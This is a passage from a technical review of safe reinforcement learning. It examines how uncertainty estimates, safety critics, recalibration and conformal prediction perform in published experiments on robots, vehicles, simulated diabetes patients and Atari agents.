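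Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simpler filter on learning agents. It adds variances from step to step instead of half-widths, leaves out the linearisation error and uses no feedback inside the plan. Only the centre of the tube has to stay in the certain set. A heuristic based on earlier successful plans enlarges the terminal set, and the filter can violate the constraints if necessary, at a large penalty. They state that their simplifications "break the formal guarantees".

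These changes can make the tube much narrower. For example, in a one-dimensional system where deviations neither grow nor shrink, with the Pendulum task's noise bound of $\epsilon = 2.41$, the proved tube has a half-width of $10\sqrt{2.41} = 15.5$ noise standard deviations at the task's ten-step horizon, even without linearisation error. The simplified tube has a half-width of $\sqrt{10 \times 2.41} = 4.9$.

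The narrower tube is more sensitive to bias. Suppose the average prediction is off by a third of a noise standard deviation in the same direction at every step, which is as large as the disagreement the threshold allows. After ten steps the error adds up to 3.3 noise standard deviations. The wider tube would have allowed for that error, but in the simplified tube it takes up about two-thirds of the half-width. If the plan runs right up to the simplified tube's margin, the chance of crossing the limit rises from 6% to 31%.

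The designer of the simplified filter also chooses how much of the predicted Gaussian the tube contains. This share was only 40% on Drone, but it applies to all 12 dimensions together, and the margin for any single limit, such as the roll angle, is much larger. The last two columns of the table follow from the noise bounds that Frauenknecht and colleagues used.

| Task | Share of the Gaussian inside the tube | Margin for one limit, in predicted standard deviations | Predicted chance of crossing that limit |
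|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 70% | 1.55 | 6.0% |
| Cartpole | 95% | 3.10 | 0.10% |
| Drone | 40% | 3.19 | 0.07% |

These are nominal risks for a single future step of a plan that goes right up to its margin. If the predicted standard deviation were half the true one, the risks would rise to 22%, 6.1% and 5.5%.

In the comparison with XMPSC, both filters supervised the same kind of learning agent on all three tasks, with eight random seeds for each. Frauenknecht and colleagues report fewer constraint violations with UPSi, especially on Cartpole and Drone, and similar final reward. UPSi also failed to find a safe plan less often and intervened more:

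| Task | Steps without a safe plan, UPSi | Steps without a safe plan, XMPSC | Actions changed, UPSi | Actions changed, XMPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% |
| Cartpole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% |

The ranges for changed actions give the lowest and highest rates during evaluation. A changed action may differ only slightly from the proposed one, because the filter makes the smallest correction it can. If UPSi doesn't find a new plan before its last one runs out, it lets the agent's own action through.

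Frauenknecht and colleagues think that XMPSC did worse because nothing stops it from exploiting errors in its model. The certain set probably contributed to the improvement, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the filters also build their tubes differently and use different solvers. Frauenknecht and colleagues also tuned UPSi by a grid search on these tasks, but ran XMPSC with the settings that Gronauer and colleagues had reported as best. Those settings may have suited the new version of Cartpole poorly, since Frauenknecht and colleagues had moved the goal to make the agent explore more. On that task, XMPSC failed to find a plan far more often than the 2% that Gronauer and colleagues gave as the worst case for most of their tasks.

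## Safety violations and uncertainty quality measured in learning agents

Most experiments on learning agents count accidents. These counts can show that one agent is safer than another, but not whether an agent's predicted probabilities are accurate. For example, an agent with a 1% risk limit that has 20 accidents in 1,000 episodes is safer than an older agent that had 40, but its observed accident rate is still twice its nominal risk. To test the predicted probabilities, researchers must record the nominal risk and compare it with how often failures occur. This takes many trials, since even 20 runs without an accident are compatible with a true risk of up to 14%.

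Few experiments are set up so that failures can be traced to the posterior. Researchers would have to change the posterior while keeping the average predictions, the policy and any fallback the same, or compare the agent with one that uses the exact posterior.

### Dropout and bootstrapping around pedestrians

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, simulated a vehicle that has to get past a moving pedestrian to reach a goal. Five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the vehicle's experience, predicted the probability of collision for 11 possible headings. Each network made 20 predictions with different dropout masks, which gave 100 predictions per heading. After training, the vehicle chose the heading with the lowest value of

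$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(P_{\text{coll}}) + 25\,E(P_{\text{coll}}) + 2\,t_{\text{goal}} ,$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. A standard deviation of 0.1 in the predicted probability therefore counts as much as a collision probability 8 percentage points higher. These weights express a preference for caution but set no limit on risk, so there is no permitted probability to compare with the collisions.

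The baseline was the same system with no weight on the variance. Lütjens and colleagues tested both systems with observations corrupted in ways not seen in training, and averaged the uncertainty over 20 sessions of 50 episodes.

| Test condition | Variance, summed over headings | Collisions compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noisy position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
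| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in every new condition. When the position was hidden, it came close to its maximum of about 2.75, which it would reach if half the predictions were 0 and half were 1. The increase did not always help the vehicle avoid collisions. With missing observations, uncertainty rose more than with noise, but the vehicle still had no fewer collisions than the baseline.

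The vehicle had trained with pedestrians who moved aside to avoid it. When it met pedestrians who did not cooperate, its uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that these pedestrians may not have been novel inputs for the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead when they are far away. They also suggest that dropout may be overconfident. Only the second explanation involves a flaw in the approximate posterior, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

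### Overconfidence on familiar data

In *DADEE*, Ataei and Dhiman (2024) found that several methods showed the opposite of the simplest account of distribution shift, in which a model's intervals are about right for familiar inputs and too narrow for unfamiliar ones. They trained small networks on 513 noisy points from a cubic curve, with a gap in the middle, and tested them on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their calibration error is the root-mean-square difference between stated and observed coverage over all levels from 0 to 100%. It is 0 for perfect calibration and about 0.58 for intervals so narrow that they contain no outcomes.

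| Method | Calibration error, familiar range | Calibration error, outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.386 | 0.263 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| SWAG | 0.433 | 0.511 |
| DEUP (learned error size) | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| DADEE (anchored ensemble plus learned error size) | 0.066 | 0.080 |

An anchored ensemble pulls each network towards its own random starting weights, which keeps the networks different where there are no data. The version of DEUP tested here trains a second network to predict the squared errors of the first.

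The ensembles did badly on familiar inputs because their intervals left out the noise. With so many data points, the networks agreed closely, so the variance between them was near zero, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.29. The deep ensemble had exactly five times as many parameters as a single network, so its networks lacked the extra noise output used by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. These results show that epistemic uncertainty alone is too small when the outcome is also noisy, not that the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty was wrong in the familiar range. Outside that range, the networks disagreed more, and the larger spread happened to cover some of the noise.

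An agent's intervals can thus be too narrow on familiar inputs because it ignored noise, and on unfamiliar inputs because it understated what it doesn't know. In Ataei and Dhiman's test, dropout and SWAG had larger errors outside the training range than inside it. This doesn't fit their conclusion that methods based on the variance between models are accurate only outside that range. The test also used only one smooth curve, and no test point was more than 0.75 units from the training range.

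### Permitted and measured error rates

Ataei and Dhiman then compared the methods on a simulated wheeled robot that drives round a couch without hitting it or the walls. This is one of the few experiments that set a permitted risk against a measured one. The controller uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. It limits how fast $h$ may fall, so the robot has to approach an obstacle more slowly as it gets closer. If $C$ is the amount by which an action satisfies that limit, the controller requires

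$$E[C] - c_p\,\mathrm{SD}[C] \ge \zeta ,$$

where $\zeta$ is a fixed margin and $c_p$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian needs for probability $p$. The robot learned its dynamics while driving. The table gives failed steps as a share of the steps on which a barrier constraint was active, over 20 runs.

| Permitted risk, $1-p$ | Dropout | Anchored ensemble | DEUP | DADEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
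| 50% | 8.9% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Every measured rate is below the permitted one, so this experiment is evidence against the view that an approximate posterior will generally make an agent break its limit. But it doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated, because a robot that is often well inside the limit will fail less than the limit allows even if its standard deviation is too small. The permitted risks are also very high, and the calculations for a robot near an edge showed that understating the standard deviation matters much more at a limit of 0.1% than at 10%.

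The top row shows that the differences between methods can't all be due to uncertainty. At a permitted risk of 50%, $c_p$ is zero, so the standard deviation drops out of the constraint. All the methods should then act on their average predictions alone, like the baseline that ignores uncertainty, which failed on 24.2% of steps. DEUP, which predicts with a single network, failed almost as often, on 21.7%. The two methods that average an ensemble failed on about 5%, probably because averaging gave them better predictions.

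Comparing the rows within a column better isolates the effect of the safety margin. Lowering the permitted risk from 50% to 10% reduced the failure rate about fifteenfold for DADEE and the anchored ensemble, but only 2.4-fold for dropout. Between 40% and 10%, dropout's failure rate barely changed, although the multiplier $c_p$ grew fivefold. This could be because dropout's standard deviation was close to zero where it failed, or because the failures came from steps on which no action satisfied the constraint and the controller used a fallback. If the rate stayed at 3.7% as the permitted risk was lowered further, dropout would exceed any limit below 3.7%.

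### Costs above the budget

Many safe-learning algorithms limit the expected cost of an episode instead of the probability of an accident. An experiment can compare the measured cost with this limit, but that does not test a predicted probability.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, propose the Uncertain Safety Critic for such problems. Critics trained to overestimate cost can make whole regions look equally dangerous, which gives the policy no direction in which to improve. The new critic is meant to overestimate only where it is uncertain or the predicted cost is high. It measures uncertainty by

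$$u(s,a) = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the network's weights, $g_i$ is the same gradient for each sample in the current training batch, and $\delta$ is a small constant. The formula resembles the variance from a linearised Laplace approximation, but it uses one batch instead of all the data. For a sample in the batch, $u$ is always below 1. It can therefore work as a weight in training without being the right size for a probability.

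A further step assigns artificial costs to the most uncertain samples by averaging the recorded costs of confidently predicted neighbours. This lowers the critic's uncertainty without new data. It could also hide a hazard that lies between safe samples, because an average can't exceed the highest cost among the neighbours. Even so, average costs were lower with this step than without it on all six simulated tasks, in both training and deployment.

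Bethell and colleagues did five training runs per method and ten deployment runs. DDPG, the baseline in the last column, is an ordinary learning algorithm with no safety mechanism.

| Task | Budget | Critic, training | Critic, deployment | DDPG, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.05 | 20.30 | 41.80 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.02 | 15.90 | 71.40 |
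| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 6.32 | 13.60 | 31.30 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.20 | 2.45 | 3.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 69.80 |

The new critic reduced cost compared with DDPG on every task, but its average deployment cost was above the budget on four of the six. These averages are imprecise because they come from ten runs, especially on CarGoal2, where the cost varied by about 25 between runs. The failures also can't be attributed to the critic's uncertainty, because cost on CarGoal2 rose by a factor of four to eight from training to deployment for every method, including DDPG, so something other than the safety critics probably contributed.

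An agent can also have a low cost because it doesn't complete its task. On the CarButton tasks, one of the compared methods had a deployment cost of zero for this reason, while the agent with the new critic completed every run. On CarGoal2, the new critic's estimates of where costs rise were the most accurate, with an error 83% below that of a standard safety critic, but its agent's deployment cost was still four times the budget.

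Bethell and colleagues call the critic's uncertainty well calibrated because prediction errors were larger where uncertainty was higher. This is evidence that the uncertainty estimates rank predictions well by error, but it doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

### Safe policies that fail on new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. The agents recommend insulin doses and meals, and must keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The researchers trained a separate policy for each combination of three age groups and three types of treatment. They trained each policy on one patient in one-day episodes, then tested it over seven days on nine patients with different metabolisms.

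Kwon and colleagues give two examples of safety requirements, which are keeping glucose in range more than 80% of the time and keeping a clinical risk index below 5. On the training patients, all of the eight algorithms but PCPO met both requirements. On new patients, none of those seven met either.

A shield that checks actions before they take effect recovered much of the loss for the better policies. It forecasts two hours of glucose for each candidate action and penalises actions that would take the patient too close to the limits. The forecasting model adapts to a new patient by combining learned glucose curves, with weights fitted to that patient's recent data. The table shows the share of time in range and how many percentage points the shield added on new patients.

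| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The predictive shield did little for PCPO because it mostly chooses among actions the policy already favours. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It gave too much insulin for high glucose, then recommended food for the resulting low, causing large swings. The predictive shield also made glucose more variable for three algorithms in patients without a pump.

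Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha$, any action the shield allows keeps the patient above 70 mg/dL for the forecast period with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The shield's threshold is 80, so $\varepsilon$ is 10. The model's root-mean-square forecast error was 4.4 mg/dL, but this doesn't determine $\alpha$. If errors at a given moment were Gaussian with mean zero, the forecast would be more than 10 too high about 1.2% of the time. Without the Gaussian assumption, this could happen up to 20% of the time. These rates are for a single moment, and a two-hour forecast has 24. The shield also departs from the theorem. It makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them, and it stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80.

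The experiment measures clinical outcomes but does not compare them with a predicted probability of harm. An approximate posterior could not have caused the failures, because the policies did not model how patients differ. They had learned from a single patient and treated the next one as the same. The shield's forecasts are also single predictions without an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which Kwon and colleagues list as future work.

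### Adding uncertainty to a safety critic

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested more directly whether an uncertainty estimate prevents accidents. Its safety critic predicts the risk of a future violation and estimates its own epistemic uncertainty. If either exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot away from danger. The experiments included two simulated tasks, pulling a block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and one real task, plugging in a USB connector with a robot arm.

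For the USB task, each method trained in three three-hour sessions on the real robot. There were on average 35 unsafe events per session with an ordinary safety critic. With the new critic, there were 32 when the recovery policy responded only to predicted risk and 15 when it also responded to uncertainty. The last two cases used the same critic and recovery policy, so the uncertainty signal is a credible cause of the 53% drop between them. The corresponding reduction was 34% for the blocks and 14% for the nut.

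This comparison shows that uncertainty helped, but it does not test whether violations stay within a permitted probability. The thresholds were set to separate 50 successful from 50 failed trials, and on the USB task the robot could take actions with a predicted risk of up to 65%. This predicted risk is not exactly a probability of violation, because the critic discounts later violations by 1% per step, so a certain violation 100 steps ahead would count as a risk of only 37%. The critic also rounds training targets below 1% up to 1%, so it isn't suited to enforcing a limit below 1%.

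Shithil and Liu also compared the critic against dropout and an ensemble of five on recorded trajectories. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe trajectories a critic flags and the share of safe ones it does not flag, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the shifted tests, they changed camera angles and object positions in simulation and added unfamiliar objects and cable layouts on the real robot.

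| Task and conditions | Ordinary critic | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Blocks, shifted | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Nut, shifted | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| USB, familiar | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| USB, shifted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The new critic did best throughout, but every method did worse under shift. On the shifted USB task, the new critic missed 43% of unsafe trajectories, the ensemble missed 57%, and dropout missed 60%.

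For the USB task, they also measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which does test stated probabilities:

| Method | ECE, familiar | ECE, shifted | Unsafe trajectories caught, familiar | Unsafe trajectories caught, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.29 | 0.13 | 67% | 40% |
| Ensemble | 0.38 | 0.30 | 82% | 43% |
| Evidential critic | 0.07 | 0.09 | 82% | 57% |

For dropout and the ensemble, measured calibration improved under shift, but they became much worse at detecting danger. This may be because the two test sets contained different proportions of failures, since average calibration error can fall when an event becomes rarer. A designer looking only at ECE would have concluded that dropout was more trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions.

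No version of the robot used dropout or an ensemble to decide when to call the recovery policy, so it is unknown whether those methods would have prevented as many accidents. Shithil and Liu argue that these methods are slower, but the ensemble needed only 8 milliseconds on a task where the robot acts every 100 milliseconds.

### What an evidential critic's uncertainty measures

The critic in this experiment is evidential, which means that a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its own prediction. It treats the training target (the log-odds of a violation) as Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, and outputs four numbers for each state and action. The number $m$ is the predicted mean, $\nu$ represents the amount of evidence for it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the unknown variance. The epistemic uncertainty is

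$$\mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

A serious objection to this method is that the data do not determine $\nu$. Training fits a Student-t distribution to the targets, and the shape of that distribution depends only on $m$, $\alpha$ and the combination $w = \beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. Different values of $\nu$ and $\beta$ can therefore fit the data equally well while giving different uncertainties:

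| $\nu$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Width $w$ of the fitted distribution | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

On the USB task, where the threshold was 0.45, the recovery policy would take over only in the first case, even though both critics predict the same distribution of targets.

Only an extra penalty in the training loss, $|z-m|(2\nu+\alpha)$ with target $z$, distinguishes the two. The penalty pushes $\nu$ down whenever the prediction is wrong. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, so the size of the uncertainty depends partly on that choice. The loss is also an average over the data, so duplicating every observation would leave the best solution unchanged, as Osband and colleagues showed for dropout.

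Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the robot arm getting stuck in one place, and tested them on 50 new recordings from the same place. Uncertainty fell steadily as the number of training recordings grew. This supports using uncertainty to warn of unfamiliar situations, but not to set the margin in a chance constraint.

### Checking predicted risks against the environment

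In the single-author preprint *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) compares predictions with outcomes far more thoroughly than the robot experiments could. Prasad examines distributional reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average. A designer can use this distribution to avoid actions with a bad worst case, and can check it in a simulator by returning to the same state thousands of times.

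The audit looks for states where the critic predicts a risk trade-off between the two best actions, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other at every level of luck. If $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distributions of reward for the two actions, the size of the trade-off is

$$\Delta = \int |F-G|\,dx - \Big|\int (F-G)\,dx\Big| .$$

A sure reward of 0.5 and a coin toss between 0 and 1 have equal means, but $\Delta$ is 0.5. If one action is simply better by a fixed amount, $\Delta$ is zero.

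Prasad trained 33 agents with three algorithms on three miniature Atari games, then selected 49 states per agent and simulated 2,000 futures for each of the two actions. A predicted trade-off counted as refuted if it was larger than the simulations could plausibly support. The simulations refuted between 40% and 95% of the top 2% of predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and algorithm. After correction for the number of tests, they confirmed no trade-offs in any of the 1,617 states. In some Breakout states, the critic predicted a trade-off even though the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same reward.

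The audit can detect real trade-offs. In a test environment where the agent chooses between a safe reward and a gamble of known size, it confirmed 96% to 100% of them, and the critic's predictions correlated with the truth at about 0.9. The same kind of critic can therefore learn risk well when the risk is simple and visible.

In a first attempt at this comparison, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so every simulated future was identical and all predicted risk looked false. A later attempt used only 200 futures per action, so chance differences between samples looked like real trade-offs.

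The high refutation rate is easy to misread because the test can refute only large predictions. When Prasad randomly shuffled each agent's predictions among its states, the audit refuted 81% of the strongest ones, compared with 79% of the real ones for the most closely studied algorithm. The critic therefore located risk no better than chance, but its strongest predictions were not shown to be worse than random. Ranking states by predicted risk also selects for large errors, as policy search does.

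Acting on the predictions had mixed results. In the Breakout states with the strongest predictions, the critic picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for a rule that considered only average reward. In Seaquest, it did so 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the rule. These figures come from about 30 states per game, and Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether the critic would do better or worse than the rule.

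The distributions in the audit describe randomness in the game under a fixed policy, which is aleatoric uncertainty, so the audit does not test a posterior over models. The main error was also different: the critthe critic predicted differences in risk that did not exist, whereas a planner with an overconfident posterior misses real risks. The results still matter for safety constraints because they show that a critic can output a plausible distribution whose spread has little to do with actual risk.

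Averaging an ensemble of five critics reduced the share of refuted predictions from 95% to 57% in Asterix but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Prasad also rescaled the predictions to match measured outcomes. This worked in the test environment, where the critic had already ranked the risks correctly. In the miniature Atari games, the rescaled predictions passed the audit only because they had shrunk so much that they no longer identified any real trade-off.

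## Recalibration, conformal prediction and caution in unfamiliar states

A designer who suspects that a model is overconfident can compare its predictions with held-out data and correct its probabilities. They can also leave the probabilities unchanged and make the agent more cautious where the model may be wrong. Most of these corrections come with a guarantee, but the agent's actions can violate the assumptions behind it, usually by changing which states the agent visits.

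### Recalibrating a dynamics model

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a recalibration step to the usual training loop. The agent splits the transitions it collects into a training set and a calibration set. It trains its dynamics model on the training set, then uses the calibration set to fit a function $R$ that corrects the model's probabilities.

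For a continuous quantity such as speed, the model outputs $F(y)$, the stated probability that the outcome will be at most $y$. If the model is calibrated, 5% of outcomes fall where $F$ is below 0.05, 10% where it is below 0.1, and so on. The observed fraction over $N$ held-out outcomes $y_t$ is

$$\hat P(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[F_t(y_t) \le p\big].$$

$R$ is an increasing curve fitted to $\hat P$, and the agent plans with $R(F(y))$ instead of $F(y)$. If 15% of outcomes fell below the model's 5% quantile, $R$ maps 5% to 15%.

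The method works with any model that outputs probabilities, and the corrected predictions become calibrated as the calibration set grows. Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives a policy's true average value over the states that the policy visits in the long run.

Their experiments measured reward. In one, a planner used a dropout network to order perishable goods for a supermarket chain. Without recalibration, it ordered too little. Recalibration reduced stock-outs from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. The total loss fell by 18%, from 20,506 units to 16,793. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a recalibrated version of the PETS planner needed about half as many samples as the original.

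Recalibration helped most when the model's assumptions were wrong. In a set of choice problems, the agent assumed that reward depended linearly on what it observed. Recalibration made no significant difference on artificial data that satisfied this assumption. On real census data, it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200.

### Errors that average calibration can hide

The same curve $R$ applies in every state, so it mostly reflects the states that are common in the calibration set. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its time near an edge, where the true standard deviation of outcomes is five times the stated one, and the model is right everywhere else. Overall, outcomes fall below the model's 1% level 1.3% of the time. After recalibration, the robot's margin for a nominal risk of 1% grows from 2.33 stated standard deviations to 2.46, but its actual risk near the edge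 is still 31%.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can underestimate the hazard. If the chance of a fall is 10% per step near the edge and zero elsewhere, a model that predicts 0.1% everywhere is calibrated for this robot. It also predicts the right number of falls, as the theorem requires, but its prediction near the edge is 100 times too low.

The theorem also defines calibration over the states that the evaluated policy visits. If the robot starts spending more time near the edge because the model predicts little danger there, the model stops being calibrated. Repeating the loop adds data from the new policy, but only after the robot has already spent that time near the edge.

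Recalibrating each step does not correct predictions over many steps. If a drift is unknown but constant, a planner that samples a new value for it at every step understates the spread of outcomes, even if its predicted distribution for each step is exact. The recalibrated version of PETS can have the same problem because, like Deep PILCO, it redraws its particles from a fitted Gaussian at each step.

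### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction constructs an interval directly from a model's past errors, so the model's own probabilities do not have to be right. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use the common split version. It sets aside $n$ examples that the model did not train on and measures the error on each. For an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, it sorts the errors and takes the $k$-th smallest, $q$, where

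$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The interval for a new prediction $\hat y$ runs from $\hat y - q$ to $\hat y + q$. With 99 held-out errors and a miss rate $\alpha$ of 5%, for example, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The proof requires only that the $n$ old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. This holds for any model and any error distribution.

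A strict limit on the miss rate requires a lot of data. For a limit of 0.1%, $k$ is at most $n$ only if $n$ is at least 999, and when $n$ is exactly 999, $q$ is the largest of the errors. With fewer examples, the only interval with the guarantee is infinitely wide. A limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999 examples.

Even with 999 examples, the 0.1% miss rate is an average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. For a particular set, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^{999}$ if the errors are independent and have a continuous distribution. The designer has a 37% chance of a miss rate above 0.1% and a 5% chance of one above 0.3%. Using the largest of 2,995 errors instead would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. The average guarantee is like a limit on expected risk, and the 95% guarantee is like a requirement for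 confidence about risk.

The guarantee is an average over situations, so it has the same weakness as recalibration. If 1% of a robot's predictions concern states near an edge, a 99% interval could miss all of them. Dividing each error by the ensemble's disagreement before sorting makes the interval wider where the members disagree more. This helps near the edge only if disagreement tends to be larger where the errors are larger.

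### A calibrated filter on the highway

Tabbara and colleagues applied the method to a learned safety filter in a simulation where a car overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. The filter's value function $V$ predicts the smallest safety margin the car will reach if a learned backup policy takes over, with zero or less meaning a crash. To calibrate $V$, they took one state from each of 10,000 trajectories, ran the backup policy from there and measured how far $V$ had overestimated the margin. The filter subtracts the resulting $q$ from every prediction and uses the backup policy if the corrected value for the next state is zero or less.

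They trained five such filters, which differed only in their random initial weights, and tested each in 50 trials at $\alpha = 6\%$. The table lists them by the size of the correction.

| Filter | Correction $q$ | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | none | 46% |

Every filter helped, but those with the largest corrections had the most violations. Calibration was therefore enough to identify the worst filter, but not to make it as safe as the others. The best four differ by only one to four crashes, and 50 trials are too few to establish differences that small.

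Tabbara and colleagues suggest that filter 2 did badly because its large correction made it too cautious. The filter called the backup policy while the other cars were still far away, but that policy had trained mostly on states where a crash was close. Lowering $\alpha$ did not reliably reduce violations, perhaps for the same reason. Tabbara and colleagues also concede that the deployed filter may break exchangeability, because they collected the calibration data with a filter that intervened later than the deployed one.

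The 6% is the allowed rate at which $V$ overestimates the backup policy's margin by more than $q$, not a limit on crashes. Tabbara and colleagues do not report how often such overestimates occurred.

The five filters combined had violations in 4% of trials. The combined filter allows an action if *any* of the five approves it, so it relies on the most optimistic prediction. If each calibrated prediction is too high 6% of the time, the highest of the five could be too high up to 30% of the time.

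### When the agent changes its policy

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe how calibration and planning can undermine each other. Suppose a car drives slowly while measuring how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. The errors are small, so the calibrated radius around each prediction is small, and the car plans to drive faster and closer to pedestrians. Pedestrians react differently to a faster car, so the old errors no longer show how large the new ones will be.

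They fix this by limiting how much each policy update can change the pedestrians' behaviour. They assume that if the car's controls change by at most $\Delta$ at any step, a pedestrian's position changes by at most $\beta_T\Delta$ over $T$ steps. The radius for the new policy is then the old calibrated radius plus $\beta_T\Delta$. For example, if the old radius was 1 metre and the update could move a pedestrian by 0.4 metres, the new radius is 1.4 metres. After driving with the new policy, the car collects new errors and recalibrates.

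This keeps the guarantee through every update, but the first policy must already be safe, and the designer has to know $\beta_T$, which depends on how strongly people react to the car. $\beta_T$ can also be very large. If a deviation could grow by 10% per step, then after 50 steps $\beta_T$ would be over 1,000 times the effect of a single step.

The method also uses a loose statistical bound, so stricter limits on the miss rate require many more runs. With 95% confidence in each round, it needs about 150 runs per round for a limit of 10%, but about 1.5 million for a limit of 0.1%.

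*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a more general way to widen the intervals, which assumes that the new distribution stays within a fixed f-divergence of the old one. The f-divergences include the KL divergence and total variation distance. If the total variation distance can be as large as 0.1%, no finite interval can guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, because the new distribution could put that much probability on arbitrarily large errors.

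Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and co-authors introduced, uses more information about the shift. It assumes covariate shift, where only the frequency of the inputs changes. Each calibration error gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

and $q$ becomes a quantile of the weighted errors. If the weights are exact, this restores the original guarantee.

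Suppose the old policy spent 1% of its steps near an edge and the new policy spends 20% there. Errors near the edge then get a weight of 20. With $n$ calibration examples, a new prediction at the edge has about $20/(n+20)$ of the total weight, and its interval is finite only if this share is at most $\alpha$. A miss rate of 0.1% therefore requires about 20,000 calibration examples instead of 999. If the old policy never went near the edge, there are no errors there to reweight.

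The weights multiply from step to step, so they become extreme for whole trajectories. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of the 100 actions in a trajectory, the weight of that trajectory is about 13,800. In practice the agent must also estimate the weights, usually with another learned model that can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

### Adjusting the intervals during use

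Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that does without exchangeability. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, give its update rule as

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to compute the current interval, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, and a success narrows it slightly. After $T$ steps, the average miss rate satisfies

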